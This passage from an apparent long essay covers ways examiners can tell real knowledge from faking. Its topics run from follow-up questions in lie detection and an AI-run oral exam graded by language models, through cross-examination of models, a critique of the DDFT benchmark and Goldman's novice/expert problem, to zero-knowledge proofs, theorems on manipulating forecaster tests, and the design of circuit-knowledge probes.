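Sometimes even the transcripts of liars and truth-tellers don't differ. *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions* (Bogaard, van der Mark and Meijer, 2019) describes an experiment in which some students planned to install a virus on a university computer and others planned to install a presentation program called SlideDog. A supposed member of the IT staff intercepted them and asked about their plans. The students planning to install the virus pretended that they had come to use SlideDog. Their answers were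 as detailed and plausible as the truthful ones, and unexpected questions produced longer answers from both groups. A truthful student who had planned a presentation for ten minutes may not have known much more about it than a liar who had spent ten minutes inventing one.

The interviewers in these experiments worked from fixed scripts, so the results don't directly contradict those of the airport trial. The interviewers could ask a question that the liar hadn't foreseen, but unlike the airport agents, they couldn't use the answer to choose the next one. This is a plausible reason for the difference, though no study has tested it by comparing the two approaches. The airport agents also had much more practice.

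Unexpected questions can trouble honest people too. Krüger, Feijoo-Fernández and Ghelfi (2025), in *Well done! Or how to Avoid Dangers of Pseudoscience*, warn that techniques of this kind can overload some people, who then look like liars. A tired passenger may well forget how she got from the station to her university twenty years ago. She should still be able to talk about other aspects of the university, so an agent who asks about several of them is less likely to accuse her wrongly.

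### When follow-ups increase faking

Follow-up questions may encourage faking in job interviews. In 2007 Julia Levashina and Michael Campion reported that candidates faked more when interviewers asked such questions. However, they measured how much faking candidates admitted to afterwards, not how often they got away with it. A candidate who invents three more details under questioning has faked more, but may also have been easier to catch.

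Follow-ups can also help a faker by hinting at the answer. Suppose a candidate describes leading a successful project, and the interviewer asks how she dealt with disagreements in the team. She now knows that the employer values handling conflict, and can invent a disagreement she settled. The interviewer cannot check the story and may be more impressed. A better follow-up would ask for something her first answer commits her to, such as what each side wanted and what the project looked like after the decision. She could still invent these details, but they would have to fit the rest of her account, and a former colleague could contradict them.

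An honest candidate may exaggerate when an interviewer keeps asking for more, because "I don't remember" starts to feel like a failure. The interviewer can reduce this pressure by saying at the start that "I don't remember" is an acceptable answer.

### An oral exam conducted by AI

Universities have largely given up oral exams because they take too much of examiners' time. At New York University, Panos Ipeirotis and Konstantinos Rizakos used AI to bring them back in an undergraduate course on managing AI products. Their students had been handing in good written analyses, but many couldn't explain a single decision in them when a teacher asked in class.

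*Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) reports on oral exams taken by 36 students in autumn 2025 and 37 in spring 2026. Each student spoke to an AI examiner from home, for an average of 22 minutes in the first group and 30 in the second. The exam had three phases, each with its own AI agent. The first agent checked the student's identity. The second asked about the student's project, including the choice of data, how the student had evaluated the result and how it might fail. The third discussed one of the course's real business cases.

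In autumn the third agent had instructions to pick a case at random from a list of eight, but it picked the same one, about the property company Zillow, in six of seven exams. After the teachers removed that case, the agent chose one about predictive policing in 14 of 22 exams. Students sat the exam over nine days, so early candidates could have told later ones what to prepare. In spring an ordinary computer program made the random choice instead. All eight cases came up, and the most frequent appeared in 8 of the 37 exams.

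The AI examiner also made mistakes that would weaken any oral exam. In autumn, 31% of its turns that included a question contained two or more separate ones. The graders had instructions to mark only the parts that the student answered, which was fair to confused students but could also have let weak ones answer only the easiest part. A program that detected these turns and made the examiner rephrase them cut the rate to 11%. When students asked the examiner to repeat a question, it often paraphrased the question instead, sometimes changing its meaning.

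### Three graders that agree

Three language models, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5, graded the transcripts. Each scored the student from 0 to 4 on five things: framing the problem, metrics and economics, risk and ethics, experimentation, and communication. Each model then read the other two's scores and reasons, without knowing which models had written them, and could revise its own. Finally, Claude combined everything into a mark out of 20.

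| | Autumn, before revision | Autumn, after | Spring, before revision | Spring, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three gave the same score | 29% | 74% | 49% | 86% |
| Scores differed by two points or more | 11% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.90 |

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between raters after correcting for chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Researchers usually regard 0.80 as good.

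The later figures are less impressive than they look, because the models had been shown one another's scores. In autumn, Gemini's average mark fell by 1.3 points after revision, from 16.3 out of 20, while Claude's rose by 0.9, from 13.0. Ipeirotis and Rizakos accept that the models may just have drifted together, but think they were reasoning, since they cited the transcript when they changed a score. A model told to justify its revisions would probably cite something whether or not it had reasoned. A better test would be to show a grader a fake assessment with random scores. If the grader moved towards those scores as readily as towards real ones, the agreement after revision would mean very little.

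Even independent graders can agree and be wrong if they share a bias. If all three models reward confident delivery, they will give the same high mark to a fluent bluffer, much as the Dr Fox audience did. Agreement shows that the marks don't depend much on the grader, but not that they measure understanding.

Ipeirotis and Rizakos make this distinction, and they also compared the marks with human judgement. An instructor and a teaching assistant graded all 36 autumn exams. The instructor's marks were closest to those of Gemini, the outlier and the most lenient model, but after reading the evidence that the stricter models cited, the instructor accepted most of their lower scores. This is weak support for the final marks, because the instructor came round to them only after reading those models' arguments. Ipeirotis and Rizakos say that the instructor had been lenient partly because of known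 gaps in the teaching, and that experts who can't see the models' marks still need to regrade a sample.

The scores on experimentation are somewhat better evidence. In autumn, when the course had spent little time on how to design experiments, students averaged 1.94 out of 4. The teachers then gave the topic more time, and the next group averaged 2.70. Extra teaching wouldn't be expected to raise scores on an exam that measured only fluency, although the students were different and the examiner had also improved. Students didn't get higher marks in longer exams. The shortest exam in autumn took nine minutes and the student got 19 out of 20, while the longest took 41 minutes and the student got 12.

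Nobody has measured how often someone without the knowledge would pass. To find out, the researchers could give volunteers a project report written by someone else, let them study it for an hour, and examine them on it as if it were their own. If the volunteers scored nearly as well as real students, high marks would be weak evidence that a student had done the work. Ipeirotis and Rizakos expect a scripted answer to fail within one or two follow-up questions, but they didn't test this with people who were trying to pass using a script.

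They also argue that a student who rehearses until she can handle any follow-up has learned the material. That is right by the definition used here, but it doesn't show that she did the project herself. She could have had a chatbot write the whole report and then studied it well enough to pass. An examiner who cares about authorship would need to ask about things the report doesn't reveal, such as what the student tried first and why she gave it up.

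### Outside help and fluent speech

The students had to record themselves on a webcam during the exam, partly to discourage cheating. A recording may show someone whispering from across the room, but not a helper outside the camera's view. It is even less useful against a second AI system that picks up the questions and sends answers to an earpiece. Ipeirotis and Rizakos concede that if a fluent student repeated such answers naturally, there would be no sign of it in the video or transcript. Follow-up questions don't solve this, because the second system receives them too. They only make relaying the answers more laborious, and the delay that might reveal the cheating looks the same as a student stopping to think.

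In autumn, the AI examiner asked "Are you there?" after five seconds of silence, often while a student was working out an answer. The teachers raised the limit to 15 seconds for the spring group, but students still complained, and the teachers now plan to raise it to 30. A longer wait is fairer to slow thinkers, but it also gives dishonest students more time to get help.

Critics say oral exams reward quick, fluent speech. A student who stammers, or who thinks in another language, may understand the subject as well as anyone and still do badly. One international student at New York University said the difficulty sometimes lay in putting the material into English under pressure, rather than in knowing it. Communication counted for 4 of the exam's 20 marks, and a hesitant answer may also have led graders to underrate the student's knowledge.

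Stress can also hide what students know. In a survey, 83% of respondents in autumn and 63% in spring found the exam more stressful than a written one. But some students who qualified for special arrangements because of anxiety said the AI examiner was less stressful than ordinary exams.

Ipeirotis and Rizakos recommend adjustable time limits, a practice session and a text version for students who can't use the spoken one. A typed exam can keep the follow-up questions, which reveal the most about what a student knows, without requiring quick speech. But typing makes it even easier for a student at home to get outside help, so a supervised room would be safer. An examiner who wants to assess speaking can mark it separately from knowledge.

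### Models that question other models

In 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues applied cross-examination to language models in *LM vs LM*. One model makes a factual claim, and a second model, the examiner, asks it a series of related questions. The examiner then looks for contradictions and decides whether the original claim is true. The method rests on the idea that a false claim is likely to conflict with the model's other answers. If a model wrongly gives a writer's birthplace as Vienna, it may later say that she first visited Austria as an adult. The method detected errors better than earlier methods on four sets of factual questions, often by a wide margin.

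Those models are long out of date, but researchers still use the approach. In 2026, for example, Mitropolsky and colleagues ran imitation games between models.

Cross-examination finds only errors that lead to contradictions, so it will miss a consistent misconception. A model may also avoid contradicting itself simply because it can refer to its earlier answers in the conversation. And some models give up a correct answer as soon as the user doubts it, so a changed answer doesn't show that the first one was a guess.

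The examiner can avoid some of these problems with a model in a way she can't with a person. She can save the conversation after the first answer and ask five different follow-ups, each in its own copy. No copy has access to the others' answers, so they can't adjust their answers to match, just as the lunch partners couldn't in Vrij and colleagues' separate interviews. If all five answers fit together, the model is probably drawing on something stable. She can also challenge some answers she knows are right to check whether the model gives in too easily.

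### The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test

Baxi (2025), in *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)*, turned this kind of questioning into a standard procedure. GPT-5.1 acts as the interviewer and takes another model through five turns about a concept such as natural selection:

1. Explain the central idea.
2. Give a concrete example from the real world.
3. Supply a detail that someone could check, such as a date or a name.
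4. Comment on something that the interviewer has invented, such as the views of a professor who doesn't exist.
5. Answer a further question about the invention.

The order is sensible because the first three turns test the model's knowledge of the subject before the trap, and the last shows whether the model only accepted the fabrication or will also add false details of its own.

Before the questions, the model receives a short text about the concept. Baxi removed none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of this text. Nine models answered questions on eight concepts at all five levels, giving 1,800 answers. Three other models gave each answer one score for accuracy and another for coherence, meaning how clear and relevant it was.

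Baxi then ranked the models by an overall score, which in simpler notation is

score = (T × R) / (A + 1 − C)

Here T is the largest share of the text that Baxi could remove before accuracy fell below 70%, and R is average coherence across the five levels. A is the average accuracy of answers with low coherence, and C is the average coherence of answers that were at least slightly accurate.

Because A is in the denominator, a model gets a lower score for being more accurate. GPT-5 had T = 1, R = 0.690, A = 0.982 and C = 0.690, which gives 0.534 and puts it seventh. If its less coherent answers had been less accurate, with A = 0.5, it would have scored 0.85 and come third. Baxi included A to penalise a mismatch between accuracy and coherence, but a muddled answer is surely better if it is true.

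This makes the paper's main finding misleading. Baxi reports a correlation of −0.817 between accuracy on the fourth turn and the overall score, and concludes that the ability to reject inventions is what makes a model robust. But the correlation is negative, so the models that handled the invention best tended to get the worst overall scores. Accuracy on each of the other four turns also correlated negatively with the score, though less strongly. Baxi checked that leaving the fourth turn out of the accuracy averages barely changed the ranking, but the formula still penalises accuracy on the other turns.

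Another of Baxi's measures supports the same conclusion. Fluent but inaccurate answers, the most dangerous kind, made up 10% to 17% of the answers from the three top-ranked models, compared with 4% for GPT-5 and 1.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which ranked last.

The labels don't match the scores either. Baxi defines models that score above 0.60 as "robust", those above 0.30 and up to 0.60 as "competent", and the rest as "brittle". Six of the nine models have the wrong label by this rule. Two that scored above 0.60 are labelled competent, and four that scored between 0.468 and 0.545 are labelled brittle, although no model scored near 0.30.

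Nine models are also too few to support Baxi's suggestion that size has little to do with robustness. The reported correlation is 0.08, but the confidence interval runs from −0.58 to 0.68, so the data are compatible with a fairly strong relationship in either direction. The eight concepts, which include recursion and Newton's second law, will have appeared many times in the training data of any of these models. Four of the nine models kept their accuracy above the threshold with no text, so removing the text barely tested them.

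The five turns would still be useful if an examiner reported the results for each turn separately and changed the trap. In Baxi's sample question, the interviewer asks the model to evaluate the thesis of an invented Cambridge professor. An expert on natural selection can't know every professor at Cambridge, and could reasonably discuss the thesis on its merits. The question would reveal more if the professor's claim conflicted with the model's earlier answers. For example, if the model has just explained that natural selection works on inherited differences, the interviewer could say the professor found that giraffes stretch their necks by reaching for leaves and pass the longer necks on to their offspring. A model that understands its own explanation should object to that claim, whether or not it realizes the professor is invented.

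## When the examiner knows less than the person examined

An examiner who tests someone with a false story about giraffes has to know that the story is false. A patient choosing a surgeon doesn't have that kind of knowledge, and neither does someone testing an AI system that is better at mathematics than she is. They need a way to recognise knowledge they don't have themselves.

In Plato's *Charmides* (translated by W. R. M. Lamb, 1927), Socrates asks how anyone could tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Critias believes in a "science of science" that lets whoever has it see what other people know. Socrates replies that someone with only this science could see that a doctor knows something, but not that he knows medicine. To find that out, the examiner would have to ask about health and disease and check whether the doctor's words were true and his treatment right. Socrates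 argues that only another doctor could do this, and concludes that craftsmen can recognise only others of their own craft.

An examiner who can't judge an expert's reasoning can still judge some of its results. For example, people who couldn't design a bridge can see whether it stands.

### Choosing between two experts

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence, each of which can mislead.

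| Evidence | What the novice can look for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | One expert answers every objection, and the other doesn't | A practised debater can do this and be wrong |
| Agreement | Other experts take one side | They may all be copying one person |
| Appraisals | Degrees, licences and ratings | The people who award them may share the mistake |
| Interests | One expert gains from being believed | A whole field may share a bias |
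| Track record | Earlier claims that anyone can now check | The expert may have been lucky |

A novice may not be able to tell whether an objection is sound, but she can notice that one expert never answers it. Goldman thinks this is some evidence about who knows more. He trusts quick, smooth replies much less, since a well-coached witness can produce them. The Dr Fox audience mistook a smooth delivery for expertise.

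Agreement is worth counting only if the experts are at least partly independent. Suppose an expert endorses a true claim 80% of the time and a false one 20% of the time. Her endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of 4. A second expert who reaches her view separately, with the same accuracy, raises the combined ratio to 16. Goldman's formula for the second expert's contribution is

P(second agrees, if the first believes the claim and it is true) / P(second agrees, if the first believes the claim and it is false)

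A guru's devoted follower is as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right. The ratio of those two probabilities is 1, so even a thousand such followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own word. The same is true of someone who follows the guru only 40% of the time, if he is just as likely to do so when the guru is wrong.

A novice can often discover an expert's financial interests more easily than the expert's mistakes. Goldman cites a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports on research funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% when drug companies funded the research. The companies may have chosen more promising drugs to study, so bias may not explain the whole gap.

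Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. His example is a prediction that there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only an astronomer can make the prediction with any confidence today, but anyone there can check it on the day. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right probably has knowledge that the novice lacks. However, the novice should choose whom to follow before the results come in, because if a thousand people guess the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, at least one of them will probably get all ten right.

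*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* points out that a novice can try to settle the disputed question herself or try to judge the experts' reliability, and that the first is very unpromising because of the experts' training. An examiner who can set her own questions can also ask one she knows the answer to, even if she has no idea how anyone could work it out.

### Two balls and a colour-blind examiner

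A colour-blind examiner has two balls that look the same to her. A candidate says that one is red and the other green. She holds them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she did. A candidate who sees the colours will know every time, but one who doesn't can only guess, so he passes one round half the time and 20 rounds in a row about once in a million (1 in 2^20).

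The examiner can mark the answers because she knows whether she swapped the balls. Like Shieber's test with two networks, hers is complete and sound, since people with the ability pass and people without it almost never do. She doesn't find out which ball is red. Cryptographers call a test like this a zero-knowledge proof, because the examiner becomes convinced of a claim and learns nothing else.

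A candidate who sees the colours but answers wrongly 1% of the time has only an 82% chance of getting through 20 rounds without a mistake. Allowing one mistake raises his chance of passing to 98%, while a guesser's chance is still only about 1 in 50,000.

A pass shows that the candidate can tell the balls apart, but not that he does it by colour, since one ball may have a scratch. The examiner can remove this cue by keeping a box of balls of each colour, labelled by a helper, and showing a fresh ball from each box the second time. Somebody who didn't see the swap should take the candidate's reply, so that the examiner can't give away the answer as Clever Hans's questioners did. She should also toss a coin to decide whether to swap. If she swaps the balls when she feels like it, and the candidate can guess what she did 60% of the time, his chance of passing all 20 rounds rises to about 1 in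 27,000.

An examiner can test some skills she doesn't have herself. If she knows no Hungarian, she can have a translator put some English sentences into Hungarian, ask the candidate to translate them back, and check whether the meaning is the same. She can also set problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. For example, she can ask which two large prime numbers multiply to make a given number, then check the answer with a single multiplication.

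These methods test only a small part of most subjects. A radiologist who can always tell two X-rays apart may still not know how to treat either patient. The examiner can't test that knowledge the same way, because she decides whether to swap the X-rays but not which treatment is right.

### Proofs of knowledge

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs in the 1980s. In 1992 Mihir Bellare and Oded Goldreich published a precise definition of a "proof of knowledge", a test that only someone with a particular piece of information can pass reliably. The information is usually a secret number, such as the key to an account. Their definition uses an extractor, a procedure that can restart the candidate at any point, ask a different question, and work out the secret from the replies.

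A scheme by Claus Schnorr shows how an extractor works. Real versions use numbers hundreds of digits long, but small ones will do here. Do the sums on a clock with 11 hours, so that 25 becomes 3. The candidate's secret is 7. At the start of a round he picks a random number, say 4, and commits himself to it without revealing it. The examiner then names a challenge from 0 to 10, and he answers

reply = 4 + 7 × challenge

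For a challenge of 3, the reply is 25, which is 3 on the clock. This reply alone doesn't reveal the secret, because any secret would have produced it with the right starting number.

Suppose the examiner could turn back time to just after the person examined picked the 4, and give him a challenge of 5 instead. His reply would be 39, or 6 on the clock. The challenges differ by 2 and the replies by 3, so twice the secret must be 3 on the clock. The secret must therefore be 7, since 14 is 3 on an 11-hour clock. The replies lie on a straight line whose slope is the secret, so two points are enough to find it.

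The examiner also needs to check replies without knowing the secret. The candidate has published the remainder when 2^7 is divided by 23, which is 13, and he commits himself to the 4 by sending the remainder for 2^4, which is 16. A correct reply satisfies

2^reply = 16 × 13^challenge

when both sides are replaced by their remainders. For the challenge of 3, both are 8. The scheme is safe only if working back from 13 to 7 would take impractically long with full-sized numbers.

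Someone without the secret can prepare for one challenge by choosing the reply first and calculating a commitment to match. He therefore passes one round in 11. Anyone who passes more often must sometimes be able to answer two different challenges after the same commitment, and then the extractor can calculate the secret. In general, let κ be the pass rate that the definition allows to someone without the secret, and let p be a candidate's actual pass rate. Whenever p is greater than κ, the extractor must find the secret in an average time of no more than

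a modest factor / (p − κ)

So anyone who passes reliably must have access to the secret, even if it is stored on a chip in his pocket and he has never seen the number.

An examiner can't return a person to an earlier point in the exchange, so she never learns the secret. She can do this with a language model by going back to a saved conversation. But two answers about photosynthesis don't combine to give knowledge of biology the way two replies in Schnorr's protocol combine to give the secret, 7. A proof of knowledge establishes that someone has one piece of information, whereas an examiner usually wants to know about an ability that covers a whole subject.

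### The man who relays chess moves

The extractor finds the secret in whatever produced the replies, which may include somebody outside the room. In Block's example, Jones exploits this by playing two chess grandmasters and copying each one's moves in his game against the other. Both games show the grandmasters' real mastery of chess. If either grandmaster could go back in time and try another move, Jones could answer only if the other went back too.

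Anybody who sees both games can tell that Jones is copying moves. If he beats one grandmaster, he loses to the other, so he always scores exactly one point out of two. The grandmasters could stop him by both playing White, because he would then face two opening moves with no reply to copy.

In 1987 Yvo Desmedt, Claude Goutier and Samy Bengio pointed out that criminals could cheat electronic identification by relaying messages. While a customer pays at a dishonest restaurant, the owner passes messages between the customer's card and an accomplice in a jeweller's shop. The jeweller's machine gets correct replies from a real card and charges the customer for a diamond.

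In 1993 Stefan Brands and David Chaum proposed timing the replies. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so if the signal goes there and back within 100 billionths of a second, the reply must have come from no more than 15 metres away. This works for a chip that answers almost instantly, but a person needs seconds to think, which is long enough to send the question round the world and get an answer back. Examiners of people have to control the room instead.

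### Forecasts that match the record

In the tests so far, the examiner could say whether each answer was right. She can't do this with a forecast of a 70% chance of rain, because a dry day doesn't make it wrong. She needs a long series of forecasts and a rule for judging them as a whole.

The obvious rule is to require calibration, which means that events happen about as often as the forecaster says they will. In an example from *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008), unemployment should rise in about 40% of the periods for which the forecaster gave a 40% chance of a rise. Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that someone who knows the real probabilities is almost certain to be calibrated in the long run, so the rule rarely fails a true expert.

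Its weakness is that a forecaster who knows nothing can pass. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) begins with a simpler test, which compares only the average forecast with the overall share of rainy days. An ignorant forecaster can pass it by forecasting a 50% chance of rain on the first day, then 100% after every rainy day and 0% after every dry one. The sum of his forecasts always differs from the number of rainy days by half a day, so after 100 days his average forecast is only half a percentage point from the true share.

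He would fail a calibration test, because it wouldn't rain on every day he had said 100%. But in 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that an ignorant forecaster can pass the test if he chooses some of his forecasts at random.

Foster later published a simpler proof that shows how. The forecaster uses only round figures such as 0%, 10% and 20%, and records for each whether it has rained too often or too seldom on the days when he used it. It can't rain too seldom on the 0% days or too often on the 100% days. So there must be two neighbouring figures, say 40% and 50%, where it has rained often enough on days given the lower one and not too often on days given the upper one. He picks between these two at random, giving the figure with the worse record a smaller chance. Rain makes the record worse at 40% and better at 50%, and a dry day does the opposite. He sets the chances so that the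 two effects nearly cancel on average, whatever the weather does. Over time, all the figures he often uses become roughly accurate.

The forecaster has to randomise because predictable forecasts can be made to fail. If it always rained after he gave a chance below 50% and stayed dry otherwise, every figure he used would be badly wrong.

### Why a stricter test doesn't help

Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that no test in a large class can reliably pass experts and also screen out ignorant forecasters. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) extended the result to every test with a deadline. In the paper, a forecaster hands in a theory that assigns probabilities to everything that might happen. Suppose that a test gives its verdict after a fixed number of days and that a true expert passes with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the real process is. Then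 an ignorant forecaster can draw a theory at random from a suitable probability distribution and pass with probability at least 1 − ε − δ, whatever happens, where δ is any positive number, however small.

In a two-day test, there are four possible sequences of weather, and the forecaster fails if the sequence that was least likely under his theory occurs. (If there is a tie, he says in advance which one counts.) The least likely of four sequences has a probability of at most 25%, so a true expert passes at least 75% of the time.

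| Sequence the theory makes least likely | Rain, rain | Rain, dry | Dry, rain | Dry, dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, rain | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Rain, dry | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Dry, rain | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Dry, dry | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

An ignorant forecaster picks one of the four rows at random. Each column has only one fail, so he passes 75% of the time whatever the weather, the same pass rate that the test guarantees a true expert.

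This test is weak, but the proof shows that a cleverer one has the same problem. Imagine a game in which the forecaster tries to pass and an opponent chooses the weather to make him fail. Both may randomise. Suppose first that the opponent has to reveal her plan before he chooses a theory. Her plan gives each sequence some probability, so it is a possible process. He can announce those probabilities, which makes him a true expert, so he passes at least 75% of the time.

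Now suppose that he has to reveal his plan first. According to John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, this costs him nothing. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss and both can randomise, each can guarantee the same result whether they go first or second:

lowest, over all processes, of his best chance of passing = best, over all his random plans, of his lowest chance of passing

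The left-hand side is at least 75% because he knows the process when he chooses. The right-hand side, his chance of passing when he knows nothing, must then also be at least 75%. For longer tests with infinitely many possible theories, the proof needs a more general version of the theorem, which introduces the small loss δ.

The proof shows that a winning plan exists but doesn't provide a way to find it, as Sandroni and Shmaya (2013) observe in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*. For a complicated test, finding the plan might take more computation than any real faker could manage. Lance Fortnow and Vohra have studied tests that exploit this.

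Keeping the test secret also gives the examiner only limited protection. Olszewski and Sandroni show that she gains nothing by choosing among several tests at random if the forecaster knows the odds of each. In one two-day example, a true expert is guaranteed to pass at least 37.5% of the time, and a forecaster who foresees the examiner's choice can get close to that rate. If the examiner instead foresees how he will randomise, she can hold him to 25%. Secrecy therefore helps in this example only if she is the better predictor of the two.

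An examiner can do better only by dropping one of the theorem's conditions: that every true expert passes no matter what process generates the outcomes, that there is a deadline, or that the forecaster is examined alone.

### Making the forecaster beat a benchmark

An examiner might pass a forecaster only if his theory gave the actual weather a higher probability than tossing a fair coin for each day would. *Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) shows that this test is easy to fake. Three days, each wet or dry, have eight possible sequences. The forecaster picks one at random, declares it impossible and gives each of the others a probability of 1/7 instead of 1/8. He beats the coin unless the sequence he ruled out occurs, so he passes at least seven times in eight. Over ten days, he passes at least 1,023 times in 1,024.

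But after ten days, his theory has assigned the actual weather only 1,024/1,023 times the probability that the coin does. The examiner can therefore require a ratio of at least 20. If the weather behaves like a fair coin, the average ratio over all possible sequences is at most 1 for any theory, so no theory has more than a 1 in 20 chance of passing. An ignorant forecaster can no longer be sure of passing, however he randomises.

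Somebody with useful knowledge can pass such a test. Suppose that each day an expert correctly gives either rain or dry weather an 80% chance. Her ratio is multiplied by 1.6 (0.8/0.5) when the likelier weather occurs and by 0.4 (0.2/0.5) when it doesn't. If the likelier weather occurs on 16 of the first 20 days, her ratio reaches about 47. But an expert who correctly believes that rain and dry weather are equally likely every day always fails. Olszewski and Sandroni accept this drawback in one of their tests, which rejects any theory that stays close to 50% too often.

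*Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009) replaces the coin with the examiner's own forecasts. The examiner starts with a prior, the probability she assigns to each process that could be generating the data, and updates it as the data come in. To pass, the expert's forecasts must end up assigning the data a higher likelihood than hers do, and must stay sufficiently different from hers. Without the second condition, a faker could gamble until he was ahead and then copy her forecasts from then on.

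Suppose the examiner believes the data come from a biased coin and considers every bias equally likely. After 70 heads in 100 tosses, she puts the chance of another head at 71/102, or about 70%. Her forecasts get closer to the truth, but slowly enough that she can still distinguish an expert who knew the bias from the start. Given her prior, the true expert passes with probability 1 and the false one with probability 0.

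The test fails true experts when the examiner would have learned the truth quickly without them. Stewart argues that this does the examiner little harm, because she hardly needs their help. A more serious problem is that the test's guarantees assume an endless series of data and depend on the examiner's prior beliefs, so she can't rely on them if the truth is something she considered very unlikely.

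### Narrowing down what could happen

Sometimes the examiner knows what kind of process produces the data. If she is sure it is a coin with a fixed bias, she can require the forecaster to state the probability of heads at the start and keep to it. After 1,000 tosses, she checks whether the share of heads is within five percentage points of his figure. A true expert will almost never fail, while an ignorant forecaster has to guess and can't guarantee himself much more than one chance in ten of passing.

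The test works because the forecaster can't hedge. If the examiner let him say that the bias might be 30% or 70%, and change his forecasts as the tosses came in, he could blend many possibilities into one theory. Sandroni and Shmaya show that the impossibility result then applies again to any test with a deadline, if the examiner knows only that the process is exchangeable, meaning that the order of the results doesn't affect their probability. They also construct a test for such processes that an ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing, but it needs an infinite series of results, not just a very accurate estimate of the bias.

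Pomatto works out exactly which sets of processes an examiner can test if she sets no common deadline. A set is testable if and only if some way of spreading belief over its processes produces forecasts very different from those of every process in the set. The set of fixed-bias coins meets this condition, because someone unsure of the bias keeps changing her forecasts, while the correct forecast for any such coin stays the same. A set made up only of small departures from one initial guess doesn't meet it. When the condition holds, the examiner can require experts to beat the forecasts of an observer who spreads her belief in this way.

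*Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) proposes a test in which the expert must name a date by which he will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. An ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing. The test suits processes with stable patterns that someone could learn from data, as in most standard statistical models, but not a process that might do anything.

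All these tests reject an expert whose theory lies outside the permitted set, even if the theory is true. An economist who correctly foresaw that an old pattern was about to break could fail because the examiner had assumed it would continue.

### Setting forecasters against one another

If one of two forecasters is a true expert, an examiner can tell which one without knowing anything about the process they are forecasting. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) describes a test that multiplies together the probabilities each forecaster gave to what happened, then compares the two products. The test reaches any desired level of reliability within a fixed time. A false expert can still do well if his forecasts are nearly always close to the true probabilities, but then it matters less which forecaster the examiner believes.

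The rival's knowledge removes the faker's safest option. Suppose that each morning a hidden coin decides whether the chance of rain that day will be 10% or 90%. A lone forecaster who says 50% every day looks like a true expert, because nobody could do better without seeing the coin. A rival who sees it will say 10% or 90%. If the likelier weather occurs on 18 of 20 days, the product of the probabilities she gave to the actual weather is about 1,600 times his. In the minimax game, the forecaster could treat the opponent's random choice between processes as a single process and announce that. This doesn't protect him when a rival knows which process was chosen.

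Feinberg and Stewart extend the calibration test to several forecasters. The examiner looks separately at the days when one forecaster gave a 40% chance of rain and another gave 30%. It can't rain on both 40% and 30% of those days, so if there are enough such days, at least one of the two must fail. A true expert passes regardless of what the others predict.

Comparing forecasters isn't enough if none of them is informed. Multiplying the probabilities still produces a winner, who may only be the luckier guesser. Feinberg and Stewart's test can fail everyone, but ignorant forecasters can pass it if they conspire to use the same random choices, so that they always give the same forecast. The test then becomes ordinary calibration, which Foster and Vohra showed that a single ignorant forecaster can pass. As with the guru's followers, a novice can't treat the conspirators' agreement as evidence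 that they know anything.

If the forecasters can't coordinate, a stricter version of the test fails all but one of them, except on a set of outcomes that is small in a technical sense. It also fails some true experts whose probabilities lie at the edge of the ranges the test uses. One ignorant forecaster may still pass, so the examiner can't assume that a forecaster who passes knows anything.

### Forecasts for days that may never come

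Most forecasters predict one day ahead, every day. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that an ignorant forecaster can pass any test that uses only these forecasts and the data so far, provided the test rarely rejects a true expert and makes every rejection at some definite date. This holds even with unlimited data.

On the first day, the examiner can require a forecast for every possible future, such as the chance of rain on Wednesday if Tuesday is wet and the chance if Tuesday is dry. Only one of these situations will occur, but she can judge the theory on both forecasts. Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg showed in 2006 that some tests of this kind pass true experts whatever process produces the events, and that no strategy lets someone without knowledge pass these tests on every sequence of events.

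This is a lot to ask of an honest forecaster. Forecasting rain or no rain for ten days requires 1,023 separate probabilities, and thirty days requires more than a billion, so in practice he would have to submit a formula or a computer program.

Even then, the examiner doesn't know how long the test will take to expose an ignorant forecaster. The theorem about deadlines also covers these tests, so he can choose any period, such as the thirty years until he retires, and randomise his forecasts so that he will probably pass until it ends.

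## Building and scoring a set of probes

An examiner who writes her own questions and knows the answers is in a much stronger position than someone judging a forecaster. She can choose questions that fakers tend to get wrong, measure how often they do, and calculate how many questions she needs. She first states what knowledge the candidate claims, then lists the ways to pass without it, and then writes questions that separate people who have the knowledge from each kind of faker. She tries the questions on both groups and sets the scoring rule before she tests any candidates.

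Suppose a college wants to know whether applicants understand simple electric circuits. "Understands circuits" is too vague to test. A more useful claim is that an applicant can predict what happens to each bulb when someone changes a circuit with one battery and up to four identical bulbs, even if the applicant has never seen that circuit. This wording shows what the test leaves out, such as wiring a house safely.

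### Questions that separate knowers from fakers

The examiner can guard against memorised answers by inventing new circuits, and against outside help by supervising the room. But some applicants have a wrong idea or a rule of thumb that often gives the right answer. The table shows what three such applicants would say.

| Question | Right answer | "Bulbs use up the current as it goes round" | "The battery always supplies the same current" | "Fewer bulbs, so the rest get brighter" |
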